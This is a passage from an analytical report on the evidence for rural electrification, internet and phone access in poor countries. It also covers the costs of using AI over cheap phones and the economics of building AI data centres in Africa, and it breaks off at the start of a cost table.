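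The figure for villages of 1,000 people is the least certain. When Burlig and Preonas instead valued the programme by its effect on spending, a village of that size had less than a 9 percent chance of recovering the cost in 20 years, which is hard to reconcile with a 13 percent return. The two methods' results are much more consistent for villages of 300 people, where the chance was below 27 percent, and 2,000 people, where it was about 91 percent.

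None of these returns would carry over to Kenya. The villages in the Kenyan experiment had an average of 535 people, and their newly connected households used about 11 kWh a month, a fifth of the Indian figure. Adding one more home to an Indian village cost about a tenth as much as the cheapest additional connection in the Kenyan estimates. A small village in a poor country with high building costs is close to the worst case for electrification, and many people who still lack power live in such villages.

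### Willingness to pay in Kenya

Gains can also differ between neighbours. Lee and colleagues returned to their Kenyan data and grouped households by how much they would pay for a connection. About 67 percent would connect only if the price was zero or close to it. Another 22 percent would pay $171 but not more than $284. The rest would either pay more or refuse even a free connection.

Random prices make it possible to estimate the effect on each kind of household, even though no one can directly observe which kind a household is. Nearly everyone who connected at $171 was a willing payer, so comparing those villages with the unsubsidised ones gives the effect on willing payers. In the villages with free connections, both kinds connected, with about three reluctant households to each willing payer, so the effect there is a weighted average of the two. Removing the willing payers' contribution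 from that average gives the effect on reluctant households. Connection raised the number of types of appliance a household owned by 83 percent among willing payers and lowered it by 11 percent among reluctant households, though the fall was indistinguishable from zero. The weighted average is a rise of about 12 percent, which hides the difference between the two groups.

Households willing to pay for a connection also used more electricity, saved more on kerosene and were more likely to have a job or a business. Their assets and health seemed to improve more, though no group's children did better in tests. Few households paid for a connection, so most of these differences are uncertain, and the pattern across outcomes is more persuasive than any single difference.

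Before the experiment, households willing to pay earned about twice as much ($24 a month against $12) and were about twice as likely to have a bank account. Yet when Lee and colleagues combined schooling, income and similar measures into an index, households with high scores did not gain more. Willingness to pay may reflect something that surveys don't measure, such as ambition or a definite plan for using the power. If the households that gain most are the better-off ones, a government that seeks the largest gains will tend to widen inequality within the village.

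### A formal model of complementary inputs

Meeks and Mahadevan (2025), in *Electricity Infrastructure*, a review of the field, describe the effects of new connections as generally positive or null and think that local economic conditions and complementary infrastructure account for the difference. The simplest way to write that idea down is:

Benefit = v × min(A, C)

A is access, the electricity in kWh a month that a connection can reliably deliver. C is complements, the electricity in kWh a month that a household could use with the appliances, skills and customers it has. The expression min(A, C) is the smaller of the two, and v is the value of each kWh used.

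A household with C = 10 and v = $0.40, the upper estimate of surplus per kWh in the Kenyan study, gains $4 a month from a connection that delivers 10 kWh. If the utility strengthens the line to deliver 100 or 200 kWh, the benefit is still $4, because the household has nothing more to plug in. The benefit cannot exceed v × C. Doubling the household's complements to 20 kWh would then double the benefit to $8. At this value per kWh, a Kenyan connection pays for itself only if the household uses about 25 kWh a month, so no improvement to the line would be enough for this household.

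The same formula predicts that better access will help a lot where people have many uses for power but the supply is poor. The Indian results fit this. In districts where villages had power for at least 10 hours a day, the return rose from 33 to 75 percent in a village of 2,000 people but stayed at 13 percent in a village of 1,000. A boom in the price of guar, a local commodity, had a similar effect to a larger population. Lee and colleagues cite Fetter and Usmani's finding that the Indian programme raised non-farm employment more in villages that were profiting from the boom.

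The formula is too strict, though, because people find ways round missing complements. A family without a television watches the neighbours', and a household with a single socket can charge phones for money. A more forgiving version is:

Benefit = v × [(A^r + C^r) ÷ 2]^(1/r)

Here r, which is at most 1, measures how well access can substitute for complements. At r = 1 the expression in brackets is the plain average of A and C, and each can fully replace the other. As r falls towards minus infinity, the formula approaches the strict one. As r approaches 0, it approaches v times the square root of A × C. The table gives the monthly benefit with v = $0.40.

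| Access (kWh) | Complements (kWh) | Strict formula | r = −1 | r close to 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | $4.00 | $4.00 | $4.00 |
| 100 | 10 | $4.00 | $7.27 | $12.65 |
| 200 | 10 | $4.00 | $7.62 | $17.89 |
| 100 | 20 | $8.00 | $13.33 | $17.89 |

With r = −1, the benefit still has a ceiling, but at $8 it is twice as high as before. With r close to 0 there is no ceiling, though a twentyfold increase in access raises the benefit only about four and a half times. Starting from 100 kWh of access and 10 of complements, with r close to 0, doubling access is worth as much as doubling complements, so a government should pay for whichever is cheaper. With r = −1, doubling complements adds about $6 and doubling access adds 35 cents.

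The Kenyan households look closest to the strict formula, since they joined a grid that could carry far more power than they used, and their use stayed low. The reanalysis by willingness to pay also fits, if willingness to pay indicates complements. The index of schooling and income does not fit, since one would expect those complements to matter most.

In practice A and C also affect each other. Meeks and Mahadevan describe a loop in which an unreliable supply discourages people from buying appliances, so they use less power and the utility earns too little to improve the supply. A reliable line may therefore increase complements over time.

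### Appliance loans and the long run

If access eventually brings its own complements, the gains should appear after some years. The United States is the usual example. The share of rural households with power rose from under 10 percent in 1935, when the Rural Electrification Administration began work, to 96 percent by 1960. Economists who have studied that era find lasting benefits.

But the Administration promoted complements as well as power lines. It made low-interest loans to farm cooperatives, which built the lines. It also taught farmers to use electricity for tasks such as cooling milk and watering crops, and an associated scheme helped households pay for appliances. Americans were also far richer. Their income per head in 1935 was about $9,600 in 2017 dollars, roughly eight times that of Kenya or India when their programmes began, and it doubled by 1960. In the model's terms, farm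 families started with a high C and the government helped to raise it further. It is unclear how much of the gain came from the power lines themselves, because the New Deal brought public works and financial reforms at about the same time.

Lee and colleagues cite a study of the Tennessee Valley Authority, the federal agency that electrified much of the American South. In it, Kline and Moretti found that the benefits were as large in farming counties as in counties that already had factories. This is harder to explain, because if factories are an important complement, the counties that had them should have gained more. The Authority may have supplied much of what the farming counties lacked, since it built roads, canals and libraries alongside its dams.

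In the Rwandan communities that Masselus and colleagues followed, by contrast, electricity use and appliance ownership stayed flat even as the share of homes near the lines that had a connection rose from 62 percent in 2013 to 82 percent in 2022. Nine years is short compared with the American record, but it is long enough for a family to buy a radio or an iron if a connection alone would lead it to do so.

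### Shared services in Burkina Faso

A formula for single households leaves out people who benefit from a neighbour's connection. Schmidt and Moradi studied such benefits in Burkina Faso, where the grid served 81 localities in 2008, mostly large towns and cities, and reached 578 smaller settlements over the next decade. In VoxDev's *How communities benefit from rural electrification in Africa* (2025), they report that only about one household in ten connected immediately and one in five after six years, so the programme would look like a failure if judged by household connections.

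Satellites nevertheless recorded much more light at night within four years, some of it probably from street lamps. Within five years, far more places had locally managed drinking-water systems that ran on grid power. Phone and radio ownership rose even among households without a connection, because people could charge their devices at a shop or a neighbour's house. More households also had bank accounts, an increase that Schmidt and Moradi link to mobile banking.

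The strict formula gives an unconnected household a benefit of zero, so these results contradict it unless it is applied to villages instead of households. In a village, one socket in a shop can serve a hundred phones, and the complements include a committee able to run a water pump. The findings also help to explain the Kenyan result. Most of Kenya's rural schools, clinics and market centres had power before the experiment began, so households in both groups could already use those services, and the experiment measured the added value of a private connection.

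There are reasons to be cautious about the Burkinabe results. Planners chose places with strong economic potential, and Schmidt and Moradi's results hold only if engineering constraints, rather than economic prospects, decided which of those places got power first. Solar remained the main source of energy for electric water pumps, so some villages might have had pumped water without the grid. Schools that gained power did not also gain more classrooms or equipment. Still, a water point that serves a whole village might be worth more than all its private connections combined, and a household's willingness to pay for a connection would not reflect that value.

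### Roads and electricity together

A road to customers is an important complement to electricity for a workshop. Moneke (2019), in *Can Big Push Infrastructure Unlock Development?*, studied Ethiopia over two decades in which the road network quadrupled and the electricity grid doubled in extent. In districts that gained only an all-weather road, service jobs increased and manufacturing jobs declined. A road lets a village sell to the town, but it also brings the town's cheaper goods into the village. Where electricity came as well, manufacturing employment recovered strongly. Household spending rose significantly only in places that had both.

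Moneke used a separate instrument for each kind of infrastructure. For electricity, Moneke drew straight lines from new hydropower dams to the capital, Addis Ababa, because places along them were much more likely to get power once a dam opened. For roads, Moneke used distance to the routes Mussolini had drawn in the 1930s to conquer the country. Most of those roads had decayed, but hundreds of small bridges survived, and Ethiopia began rebuilding its network from them. The objection to the South African instrument applies here too, since a transmission line or an old military road may have brought other changes with it, though Moneke at least measured roads and power separately.

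Moneke then used an economic model to estimate the effect on welfare. Roads and electricity together raised welfare by at least 11 percent, while roads alone would have raised it by 2 percent and electricity alone by 0.7 percent. The two investments are complements, since their joint gain is far more than the 2.7 percent sum of their separate gains. The small separate gains fit the relaxed formula better than the strict one. However, the separate gains are simulated, and the model assumes that electricity raises productivity only in manufacturing and services, so part of the result comes from how Moneke built the model.

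World Bank researchers have found a similar pattern across a wider area. Herrera Dappe and Lebrand (2021), in *Infrastructure and Structural Change in the Horn of Africa*, estimated that roads and electricity together reduced agriculture's share of employment 2.5 times as much as roads alone. The World Bank's *How does infrastructure investment promote economic development in fragile regions of Africa?* reports a reduction of 9 percentage points with roads alone and up to 20 points with both. Most of the additional workers who left agriculture went into manufacturing. Around Lake Chad, roads and electricity together reduced the share by up to 23 points, but people moved mainly into services.

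The ratio of 2.5 does not prove that roads and electricity are complements. If electricity alone had moved 1.5 times as many workers as roads alone, the two effects would add up to 2.5. Workers who leave farming also do not necessarily earn more. The World Bank's simulations address income more directly, although they describe future projects. In Somalia, planned transport links would raise yearly real income by 1.4 percent, or by 6.2 percent with major improvements in electricity, and by 10 percent if border delays also fell. In *Infrastructure and Structural Change in Africa*, a later article covering both regions, Herrera Dappe and Lebrand (2024) found that adding fast internet to roads and electricity moved still more workers out of farming.

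## Internet access and what people gain from it

In rural Kenya, many households lived close to power lines but could not afford to connect to them. Similarly, most people who are offline today live within reach of a mobile network but do not use it.

### Who is offline

The International Telecommunication Union (ITU, 2026), the United Nations agency for digital technologies, estimates that 6.3 billion people, or 76 percent of the world's population, use the internet and that 2 billion do not. In high-income countries, 93 percent of people are online, compared with 32 percent in low-income countries.

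GSMA (2026), the trade association of mobile operators, divides non-users by whether mobile broadband covers the place where they live. About 3.1 billion people have coverage but do not use it (the usage gap), and roughly 300 million have no coverage (the coverage gap). GSMA counts more non-users than ITU mainly because it counts as users only people who go online with their own mobile device, whereas ITU also includes people who borrow a phone or use a computer at work. GSMA's 4.8 billion users and 3.4 billion non-users add up to the whole world population, including babies, so the usage gap can never close completely.

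The usage gap is widest in Africa. Mobile broadband reaches 92 percent of Africans, but only 28 percent use it on their own device, according to GSMA's *Africa's Digital Progress Accelerates* (2026). The share of Africans without coverage fell from 41 percent in 2015 to 9 percent in 2024. Over the same period, the share who had coverage but didn't use it grew by nearly 20 points to 64 percent, according to TelecomLead's *Africa Mobile Internet Usage Gap Widens*. Coverage rose 32 points, while use rose only about 12.

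Price is a large part of the reason many people are offline. The usual target is for a basic monthly data package to cost no more than 2 percent of average income. The global median is now 1.2 percent, but in the least developed countries it is 6.1 percent. ITU (2025) estimated that mobile broadband costs the poorest 40 percent of people in the least developed and low-income countries about 20 percent of their income. Countries with cheaper data have more users and more traffic per subscription, but they also tend to be richer, so this comparison doesn't show how many people would go online if the price fell.

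In GSMA's surveys in low- and middle-income countries, the price of a handset was the main barrier to getting online, followed by a lack of digital skills. At the end of 2025, an entry-level phone with internet access cost the poorest fifth of people in these countries 44 percent of a month's income, and 76 percent in Sub-Saharan Africa.

Phones have since become more expensive, which GSMA blames on the AI boom, because data centres and phones both need memory chips. Memory prices more than doubled in the six months to early 2026, then rose by another 80 to 90 percent in the second quarter. Smartphone shipments to Africa fell from 22.8 million in the third quarter of 2025 to 13.7 million a year later, according to figures from the research firm Omdia in Telecompaper's *African smartphone shipments plunge 40% in Q3* (2026). Shipments of phones under $100 fell by nearly 70 percent, while those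 of basic phones rose by 27 percent, according to 凤凰网's *暴跌40%！全球最惨手机市场诞生* (2026), a Chinese news report on the same figures. Memory now makes up more than 64 percent of the component cost of a phone that sells for under $99. Spending on AI infrastructure has thus raised the price of the device most people would need to use AI.

### What the gaps imply for towers, cables and satellites

Closing the coverage gap entirely, with new towers or satellite capacity, would reach 300 million people. If they went online at the African rate, which is 28 in every 92 people with a signal, about 90 million would become users. Persuading a tenth of the people in the usage gap to go online would add 310 million. GSMA also estimated, before memory prices rose, that almost 1.6 billion people who already had coverage could afford a $30 smartphone, more than five times the number of people in the coverage gap.

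Reaching the remaining 300 million people is probably expensive, because operators have already built in the profitable places. Satellites avoid the cost of building towers across remote areas, but customers still need a device and must pay every month. In the Center for Global Development post that introduced the comparison with electricity, Chia doubted that the more than 600 million people living on less than $2.15 a day could afford even a subsidised connection.

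Cables and better networks can still help places that already have a signal. A new submarine cable can lower the wholesale price of data for a whole country, and so lower what users pay. ITU also lists weak electricity supply among the causes of high prices in Sub-Saharan Africa, where operators run many masts on diesel generators, so some spending on the grid may make data cheaper. Existing service can also be poor. 5G reaches 4 percent of people in low-income countries, and the average subscription there uses 3.4 gigabytes (GB) a month, compared with 20 GB in high-income countries.

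GSMA has estimated that closing the usage gap would add $3.5 trillion to the world economy between 2023 and 2030. Its members would sell the extra subscriptions, and the estimate depends on how much each new user gains. Studies comparing people with and without access provide better evidence of that gain.

### Submarine cables and mobile broadband

The best-known study of internet access in Africa is *The Arrival of Fast Internet and Employment in Africa* by Hjort and Poulsen (2019). Before about 2010, most of the continent relied on slow, expensive satellite links. Submarine cables then reached the coast in one country after another, and existing land cables carried the faster service inland. Hjort and Poulsen used surveys from 12 countries to compare employment before and after each country's submarine cable arrived, in places very close to the land cables and places a little further away.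 Their method assumes that employment in both groups of places would have grown at the same pace without the submarine cables.

"The Arrival of Fast Internet and Employment in Africa" found that fast internet raised the chance that a person had a job by 3.1 percent in South Africa, and by 6.9 and 13.2 percent in two groups of other African countries. The new jobs were mostly in skilled occupations, but less educated workers gained employment too. Little of the increase seemed to come from jobs moving from one place to another. More firms opened in South Africa, manufacturers in Ethiopia became more productive, and firms in several other countries exported more.

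David Roodman re-examined the study in a 2024 comment and found that most of these results did not hold up under reasonable changes to the method. Hjort and Poulsen had counted a place as connected if it was within about 500 metres of a land cable. Roodman saw no technical reason for that distance, and most of the survey data could not locate people so precisely. One of the main surveys deliberately shifts the coordinates of rural villages by up to 5 kilometres to protect privacy, so many connected households would be counted as unconnected, and vice versa. The results also weakened when Roodman located the survey sites differently. The study used night-time light as a sign of economic growth, but the satellites recording it changed at the end of 2009, just as many cables were landing. The cables may still have created jobs, but like the Brazilian study based on an imaginary grid, this one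 is now weak evidence.

Studies of mobile broadband also report large gains. *The Welfare Effects of Mobile Broadband Internet* (Bahia et al., 2020) combined three rounds of a Nigerian household survey with operators' records of where they had switched on 3G and 4G between 2010 and 2016. The survey returned to the same households, making it possible to compare each one before and after coverage. After a year of coverage, household consumption was about 6 percent higher and the share of households in extreme poverty was about 4 percentage points lower. After two years or more, that share was about 7 points lower. The gains came largely from more people working, especially women.

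*Mobile Broadband Internet, Poverty and Labor Outcomes in Tanzania* (2021) found that with 3G coverage, consumption rose, poverty fell, and people moved from farm work into wage jobs and small businesses. Younger and more skilled men gained most. Among women, the more skilled moved out of farming.

The size of these effects is a little hard to believe. The 6 percent in Nigeria is an average over all households with coverage, including those where nobody went online. If one in four households did go online, each would need a gain of about 24 percent to produce that average, unless households that stayed offline gained as well. Some spillover is likely, as when one trader with a phone learns the city price and the whole market adjusts. But operators also prefer to build where they expect incomes to grow. Comparing a household with its own past does not correct for this preference, although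 it removes fixed differences between places.

### Phones

Evidence on simpler phones is older and in some ways stronger. Jensen (2007), in *The Digital Provide*, followed fishermen in the Indian state of Kerala as operators introduced mobile coverage along the coast in stages. Before coverage arrived, crews landed their catch at the local beach and threw away fish when there were too few buyers. With phones, they called several markets from the sea, which didn't require the internet. Prices along the coast converged, and waste, previously 5 to 8 percent of the catch, almost disappeared. Fishermen's profits rose by 8 percent and consumers paid 4 percent less.

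Suri and Jack (2016) estimated that access to the payment service M-PESA had lifted 194,000 Kenyan households out of poverty, about 2 percent of the country's households. They compared areas where the number of M-PESA agents grew quickly with areas where it grew slowly. Many of the gains went to households headed by women, and some women moved from farming into business.

There are fewer randomised trials. In Tanzania, Roessler and colleagues gave smartphones, basic phones or cash to low-income women who had no phone (*The Economic Impact of Mobile Phone Ownership*, 2021). About a year later, consumption per person was roughly 20 percent higher in households given smartphones than in the comparison group. The researchers included a cash group because a free handset is also a gift that the owner can sell. This is a large effect from one trial, and repeating it elsewhere would be valuable.

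### Laptops and internet for schoolchildren

Peru ran one of the largest tests of whether children learn more when they are simply given technology. The government bought laptops for hundreds of thousands of pupils under One Laptop per Child, an international scheme that designed a cheap, sturdy machine for poor countries. In *Technology and Child Development*, Cristia and colleagues (2017) compared about 320 rural primary schools, some of which the government had chosen by lot to receive laptops first. After 15 months, those schools had 1.18 computers per pupil, compared with 0.12 in schools without the programme. Scores in mathematics and reading did not improve. Pupils did slightly better in tests of abstract reasoning and verbal fluency, which gave supporters some hope of a later benefit.

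In *Laptops in the Long Run* (2024), Cueto and colleagues used ten years of records from 531 schools and found that laptops had no significant effect on school performance, secondary school completion or university enrolment. There were signs that pupils moved up through the grades more slowly. Children became better at using computers but not at reasoning. Their teachers had received some training, but were no more skilled with the technology and seldom used it in class.

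Almost none of the rural schools had internet, but a trial in the capital, Lima, makes it less likely that this explains their results. Malamud and colleagues (2019), in *Do Children Benefit from Internet Access?*, randomly gave some children a laptop with fast internet at home, others only a laptop, and others neither. The children with a connection learned to use the internet but did no better in mathematics, reading or school grades than the other two groups.

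Two other studies had better results. Kho, Lakdawala and Nakasone examined Peruvian public schools that gained internet access at different times, and found a modest rise in mathematics scores that grew over the years. They suggest that the gains grew because schools needed time to hire teachers with computer training. In *Restricted Access* (2022), Derksen and colleagues gave randomly chosen boarding-school pupils in Malawi access to Wikipedia and nothing else online. English examination scores rose by 0.10 of a standard deviation, and by 0.20 among the weakest pupils, who used Wikipedia as reading material as well as a reference source. The limit on what pupils could open may have mattered as much as the connection.

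### Is the record better than that of electricity?

Internet access probably does more than electricity for adults' work and spending. The headline numbers overstate this advantage, because the largest estimates for both technologies come from studies that compare places, and several of these have failed under re-examination. Trials that randomised access for households give a fairer comparison. Kenyan families given a free grid connection had no measurable gain in consumption after 32 months, while Tanzanian families given a free smartphone had a large gain after about a year. This comparison rests on one trial of each technology, in different countries and with different people. For children's learning there is no clear difference, since neither electricity nor laptops raised test scores.

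The strongest reason to expect a better record is that poor families buy phones without a subsidy. Most households in the Kenyan comparison group already had a mobile phone, but almost none would pay the full price for a power connection. Price explains part of the difference, since a phone cost as little as $8, but these families still found a phone worth buying. A basic phone also needs little besides airtime, a way to charge it and somebody to call.

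Smartphones lose some of this advantage, since they cost more and require literacy, digital skills and content in a language the user reads. The 3.1 billion people in the usage gap often lack these complements, and the Peruvian laptops show that a device may do little without them.

### What AI needs from a connection

A conversation with an AI model uses very little data because the model runs in a distant data centre and only a few lines of text travel each way. A web page, by contrast, also sends images, advertising and program code.

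In *Could AI Leapfrog the Web?*, Björkegren, Choi and colleagues (2025) compared an AI chatbot with web search for teachers in Sierra Leone who already used WhatsApp but had trouble using the web. The researchers put the chatbot inside WhatsApp, and about 500 teachers sent it 40,350 questions over 17 months. The researchers then ran the same questions through Google. A web page used on average 3,107 times as much data as an AI reply, and the AI reply cost 98 percent less, even with computing costs included. Other teachers, who did not know the source of each answer, rated the AI answers as more relevant, helpful and correct. Only 2 percent of the pages Google returned came from Sierra Leone, while 86 percent came from American domains.

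The ratio of 3,107 is less certain than it looks. OpenAI's summary of a conversation with Björkegren gives an average page of about 2.5 megabytes (MB), an AI answer of a few kilobytes (KB) and a ratio of over 700. For a page of that size, a ratio of 700 implies an answer of about 3.6 KB, while 3,107 implies about 0.8 KB, little more than the bare text. In either case, the data for the answer costs almost nothing, and nearly all of the remaining cost is inference, the computing that produces the reply. In slides on an earlier version, Björkegren put the saving at 87 percent, and the later rise to 98 percent probably reflects cheaper models. A model that reasons at length before answering would cost more to run but would use no more of the user's data.

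But cheap data did not lead to heavy use. Teachers asked 40,350 questions, about five each per month, and 53 percent used the chatbot at least every 30 days on average. They may have had few questions they thought a chatbot could answer, much as a lack of uses kept electricity consumption low in Kenya.

Outages disrupt some uses of AI more than others. Global Voices' *A lack of electricity and internet access hinders AI adoption* (2026) describes work sessions in Sub-Saharan Africa that drop every ten minutes, and delays that make real-time services unusable. A messaging app can store a question and send it when the signal returns, but a live voice conversation breaks off, and business software built around a remote model stops working. When the power fails, the data centre abroad keeps running, so a user needs only a charged phone and a working mast. A small solar panel can charge the phone,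 but the mast needs a battery or a generator, which users pay for through the price of data.

### AI over ordinary calls and text messages

People without a smartphone can still use an AI model by calling a phone number. A server turns the caller's speech into text, passes it to the model, and reads the answer aloud. Because all the computing happens on the server, the service can work on the cheapest phones and on 2G, the oldest mobile network still in wide use. When the Center for Global Development post appeared, the company Viamo was testing such a service, called Ask Viamo Anything. It was meant to replace recorded menus in which a caller presses 1 for advice on pregnancy and 2 for the nearest clinic.

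Language is the main difficulty for voice services. A 2G call carries a narrow band of sound, which makes speech harder to recognise. Many of the people who would most need a voice service speak languages with few recordings to train on, and some of these languages have no standard written form.

Text messages avoid the speech problem but require literacy. The mobile operator Africell offers a subscription called AfriGPT in Sierra Leone, The Gambia and elsewhere that lets customers text ChatGPT without buying data. A single message holds 160 characters in the Latin alphabet, so an answer of 800 characters takes at least five messages. Researchers at Oxford are studying the chat histories and plan randomised trials of the service's effect on learning and access to information, according to the Oxford Internet Institute's *Johanna Barop* project page.

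### What a month of AI use would cost

The table assumes a person with an income of $50 a month who has ten exchanges a day with an AI model, or 300 a month, sixty times as many as the Sierra Leonean teachers. GSMA's figures imply roughly this income for the poorest fifth of Sub-Saharan Africans, since a typical entry-level smartphone there cost about $39 in 2024. The table also assumes that a text exchange uses 5 KB and that a voice exchange has one minute of sound, which uses 120 KB as recorded messages or 500 KB as a live internet call. The first price, $1.01 per GB, is what Björkegren used for Sierra Leone. The second, $15, is 10 percent of an average monthly income of $150, the top of the range that Global Voices gives for many African countries.

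| 300 exchanges a month | Data used | Cost at $1.01 per GB | Cost at $15 per GB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text messages in an app | 1.5 MB | $0.002 | $0.02 |
| Recorded voice messages | 36 MB | $0.04 | $0.54 |
| Live voice over the internet | 150 MB | $0.15 | $2.25 |
| One web page each, for comparison | 750 MB | $0.76 | $11.25 |

Text costs a poor user almost nothing at either price. Live voice costs 0.3 percent of the user's monthly income at the lower price and 4.5 percent at the higher one, which is above the 2 percent target for a whole month of mobile broadband. These figures assume that people can buy data in very small amounts. Someone who has to buy a 1 GB package pays for the whole package, however little data the AI uses.

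The phone costs much more than the data. Spread over two years, a $39 smartphone costs $1.63 a month, or 3.3 percent of the monthly income, but the owner usually has to pay the full price at once. An $8 basic phone costs 33 cents a month over the same period, and its owner could use AI through ordinary voice calls. Safaricom, the Kenyan operator, charged less than $1 for three hours of talk time. At that rate, 300 minutes a month would cost up to $1.67, for a total of about $2 with the phone.

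At those prices, a basic phone is cheaper for anyone who talks to the model for less than about eight minutes a day. If the cheapest smartphone costs $75, the price at which Omdia's analyst thinks manufacturers can barely make a profit, the break-even point rises to about 17 minutes a day. A smartphone does many other things, so its owner would not count the whole price as a cost of using AI. But for a family that would otherwise have no phone, the rise in memory prices has made the voice call a much better bargain than it was a year ago.

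## Domestic computing power compared with rented AI services

Someone who calls an AI model from a basic phone may be using chips on another continent. Many governments would like to have such chips in their own countries, and companies have asked at least one government to help pay for them. Whether that is a good use of public money depends largely on what people would do with the chips and how many hours a day they would use them.

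### Training and inference

A developer trains a model by feeding it huge amounts of text, images or sound and repeatedly adjusting its weights, the billions of numbers that determine its answers. Training a leading model takes thousands of chips working together for weeks or months. The chips constantly exchange results, so they generally have to be close to one another. Inference means running the finished model. Each request is a small, separate job that one chip or a few linked chips can finish in seconds, and their location has little effect on the answer.

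Most people and firms need only inference. Even a ministry that wants a chatbot in a local language rarely has to train one from scratch. It can take an open-weight model, whose developer has published the weights, and train it further on local text or recordings, which takes far fewer chips. Small language projects like this don't need a national data centre. *Take the Train* (Manouan, Anagbah and colleagues, 2025), a survey of computing in Africa, reports that a Senegalese group called GalsenAI used computing power provided by a start-up to build a program that reads Wolof aloud.

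Distance slows responses from rented AI services a little. Manouan and colleagues cite measurements in which a signal took 74 to 84 milliseconds to go from African users to Amazon's or Microsoft's servers and back, compared with 12 to 15 in Europe and North America. Nobody would notice this delay in a text chat, where a reply takes seconds to write, but it matters more in a live voice conversation. A data centre in one African country may still be slow to reach from neighbouring countries, because nearly half of the traffic between African countries passes through exchange points outside the continent.

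Payment is probably a bigger obstacle to renting. Cloud companies usually require a bank card and seldom accept mobile money, and only 4.2 percent of people in Sub-Saharan Africa had a credit card in 2021. A local reseller that took mobile money could solve this without owning any chips. Cloud companies also charge in dollars, so a Nigerian start-up pays more whenever the naira falls. A local data centre would only partly reduce that risk, since it buys its chips in dollars.

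### Where the chips are

A country can have compute in several senses. *AI Compute Sovereignty* (Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu, 2025) examines how much AI compute is on a country's territory and the nationalities of the data centres' owners and the chipmakers. It covers nine leading cloud providers from the United States, China and Europe, which together have about 70 percent of the world market.

ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty* reports that the nine companies had 225 cloud regions, which are clusters of large linked data centres. Of these, 132 contained AI chips, spread over 33 countries. In 24 of those countries the chips were suitable for training, and in the other nine only for inference. The United States had 26 of the regions with AI chips, China 22 and the European Union 27. Brazil was the only country in South America with any, and South Africa the only one in Africa. An earlier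 paper, *Compute North vs. Compute South* by Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins, divided the world along similar lines. Manouan and colleagues put most of Africa in the "compute desert", where public cloud computing for AI is scarcely available.

Only the United States, China and a handful of European countries have data centres that their own providers run. American companies supply over 95 percent of the world's AI accelerators, and only the United States and China have suppliers of their own, according to Voronoi's *The World's AI Compute Hubs*, a summary of the Oxford data. Germany and France therefore depend on foreign chips, as Kenya does.

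The census left out smaller local providers, which are most of what is new in Africa. It would exclude Cassava's Cape Town site and Egypt's first "AI factory" (the industry's name for a data centre full of AI chips). Vodafone Egypt and Cassava launched the Egyptian site in September to rent Nvidia chips to government bodies and businesses (Whitehead, 2026, *Vodafone Egypt and Cassava Launch Egypt's First AI Factory*). Egypt now has AI chips on its territory, but Nvidia designed them, and Vodafone Egypt belongs to the South African group Vodacom.

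Even with these additions, Africa has well under 1 percent of the world's data centre capacity. According to Africa Confidential's *Data centre boom hits power shortages* (2026), only 5 percent of African businesses say they have the affordable AI they need. However, more data centres in Africa would not necessarily make AI cheaper for them.

### What happened to the announced projects

East Africa's most prominent data centre project has stalled. In May 2024, during a state visit to Washington, Kenya's president, William Ruto, announced a $1 billion data centre at Olkaria in the Rift Valley. Microsoft and G42, an Abu Dhabi technology company, were to develop it and run it on geothermal power. It would start at about 100 megawatts and grow to 1 gigawatt, with the first phase due to open in May 2026. The developers had yet to break ground in September 2025, and in May 2026 Semafor's *Energy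 shortfall ‘problem’ scuppers Kenya’s $1B Microsoft data center* (2026) reported that the project was unlikely to go ahead.

Ruto blamed a lack of power. Kenya has about 3,000 megawatts of capacity and a peak demand of about 2,400, so the full gigawatt would have been impossible. But the first phase needed only about 3 percent of the country's capacity. *A $1 billion Microsoft data center is stalling* (Tolomia, 2026) gives a reason that applies to the first phase too. Microsoft and G42 wanted the government to guarantee that it would buy a fixed amount of computing capacity every year, and the government would not guarantee as much as they required. At least part of the dispute was therefore over who would pay for unused capacity. Sandy Okoth of Invest Kenya, quoted in allAfrica's *Africa's AI Future Hinges On Smaller, Local Data Centres* (2026), said that the guarantees would have made taxpayers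 "de facto liability bearers in a private sector investment".

Kenyan officials say talks continue, and a 60-megawatt version with the local developer EcoCloud is under discussion. Smaller private projects have moved faster. Nxtra, a subsidiary of the mobile operator Airtel Africa, began building a 44-megawatt data centre at Tatu City in September 2025 and planned to finish it this year. It could more than double the load of East Africa's working data centres, which a 2025 industry report put at 30 megawatts in total. The site will serve ordinary cloud customers as well as AI. *Greek Firm Proposes $1.5bn Off-Grid AI Data Centre in Mombasa* (Whitehead, 2026) reports that in August the Greek company Amaco Energy Group proposed a $1.5 billion AI data centre in Mombasa that would run entirely off the national grid. After the experience at Olkaria, it would be sensible to wait for construction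 before counting on this project.

In Uganda, Synectics Technologies and Schneider Electric want to build a 100-megawatt facility, similar in scale to Olkaria's first phase, inside the 600-megawatt Karuma hydropower station. Nvidia is among the partners. The first phase, a 15-megawatt AI module and a 10-megawatt supercomputer, was due in the second half of 2026, with full capacity a year later. Building beside a dam avoids the weak transmission grid, but the facility would take a sixth of the station's output, and its operators would still have to find customers.

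Cassava has the best record of building and filling a site. Its 2025 plan was for up to 12,000 GPUs in South Africa, Egypt, Nigeria, Kenya and Morocco. The Cape Town site has more than 2,000, about a sixth of the planned number. The company now talks of 40,000 by 2030 and has room in Johannesburg for a 20-megawatt installation, enough for about 8,000 GPUs. One executive told Bannier (2026), in *Cassava maps path to 40,000 GPUs*, that its AI factories had filled sooner than expected, and another said the final number of GPUs would depend on what customers needed.

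The full site is good evidence of unmet demand, although the report that it is full comes from the company and from unnamed people quoted by Bloomberg. A full site doesn't show that customers would take up 40,000 chips as readily. The first 2,000 went to the customers who wanted them most, in a country with large banks and universities. As with the Kenyan power connections, demand may fall quickly after the most eager buyers are served.

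### The cost of an hour of computing

The cost of using a chip depends heavily on utilisation, which is the share of the hours in a year when somebody is using it:

Cost per chip-hour = (yearly capital cost + power + staff) ÷ (8,760 × utilisation)

The owner of a chip pays nearly all of its yearly cost whether or not it is in use, so a chip that is busy 10 percent of the time costs about eight times as much per useful hour as one that is busy 80 percent of the time.

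For a rough capital cost, Manouan and colleagues put Cassava's plan at $720 million for up to 12,000 GPUs, or at least $60,000 each, which presumably includes servers and buildings. If the equipment lasts five years, that is $12,000 a year. Cassava's estimate of 100 megawatts for 40,000 GPUs implies 2.5 kilowatts each, including cooling and other equipment. At an assumed price of $0.15 per kWh, power costs $3,285 a year. If a site of 2,000 GPUs employs 50 people at an average cost of $30,000, staff add $750 per GPU. The total is $16,035 per GPU per year.

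The second column of costs adds interest at 15 percent a year, which may be closer to what a company in a poor country would pay. The last column leaves out interest but assumes the equipment is obsolete after three years.

| Utilisation | Five-year life, no interest | Five-year life, 15% interest | Three-year life, no interest |
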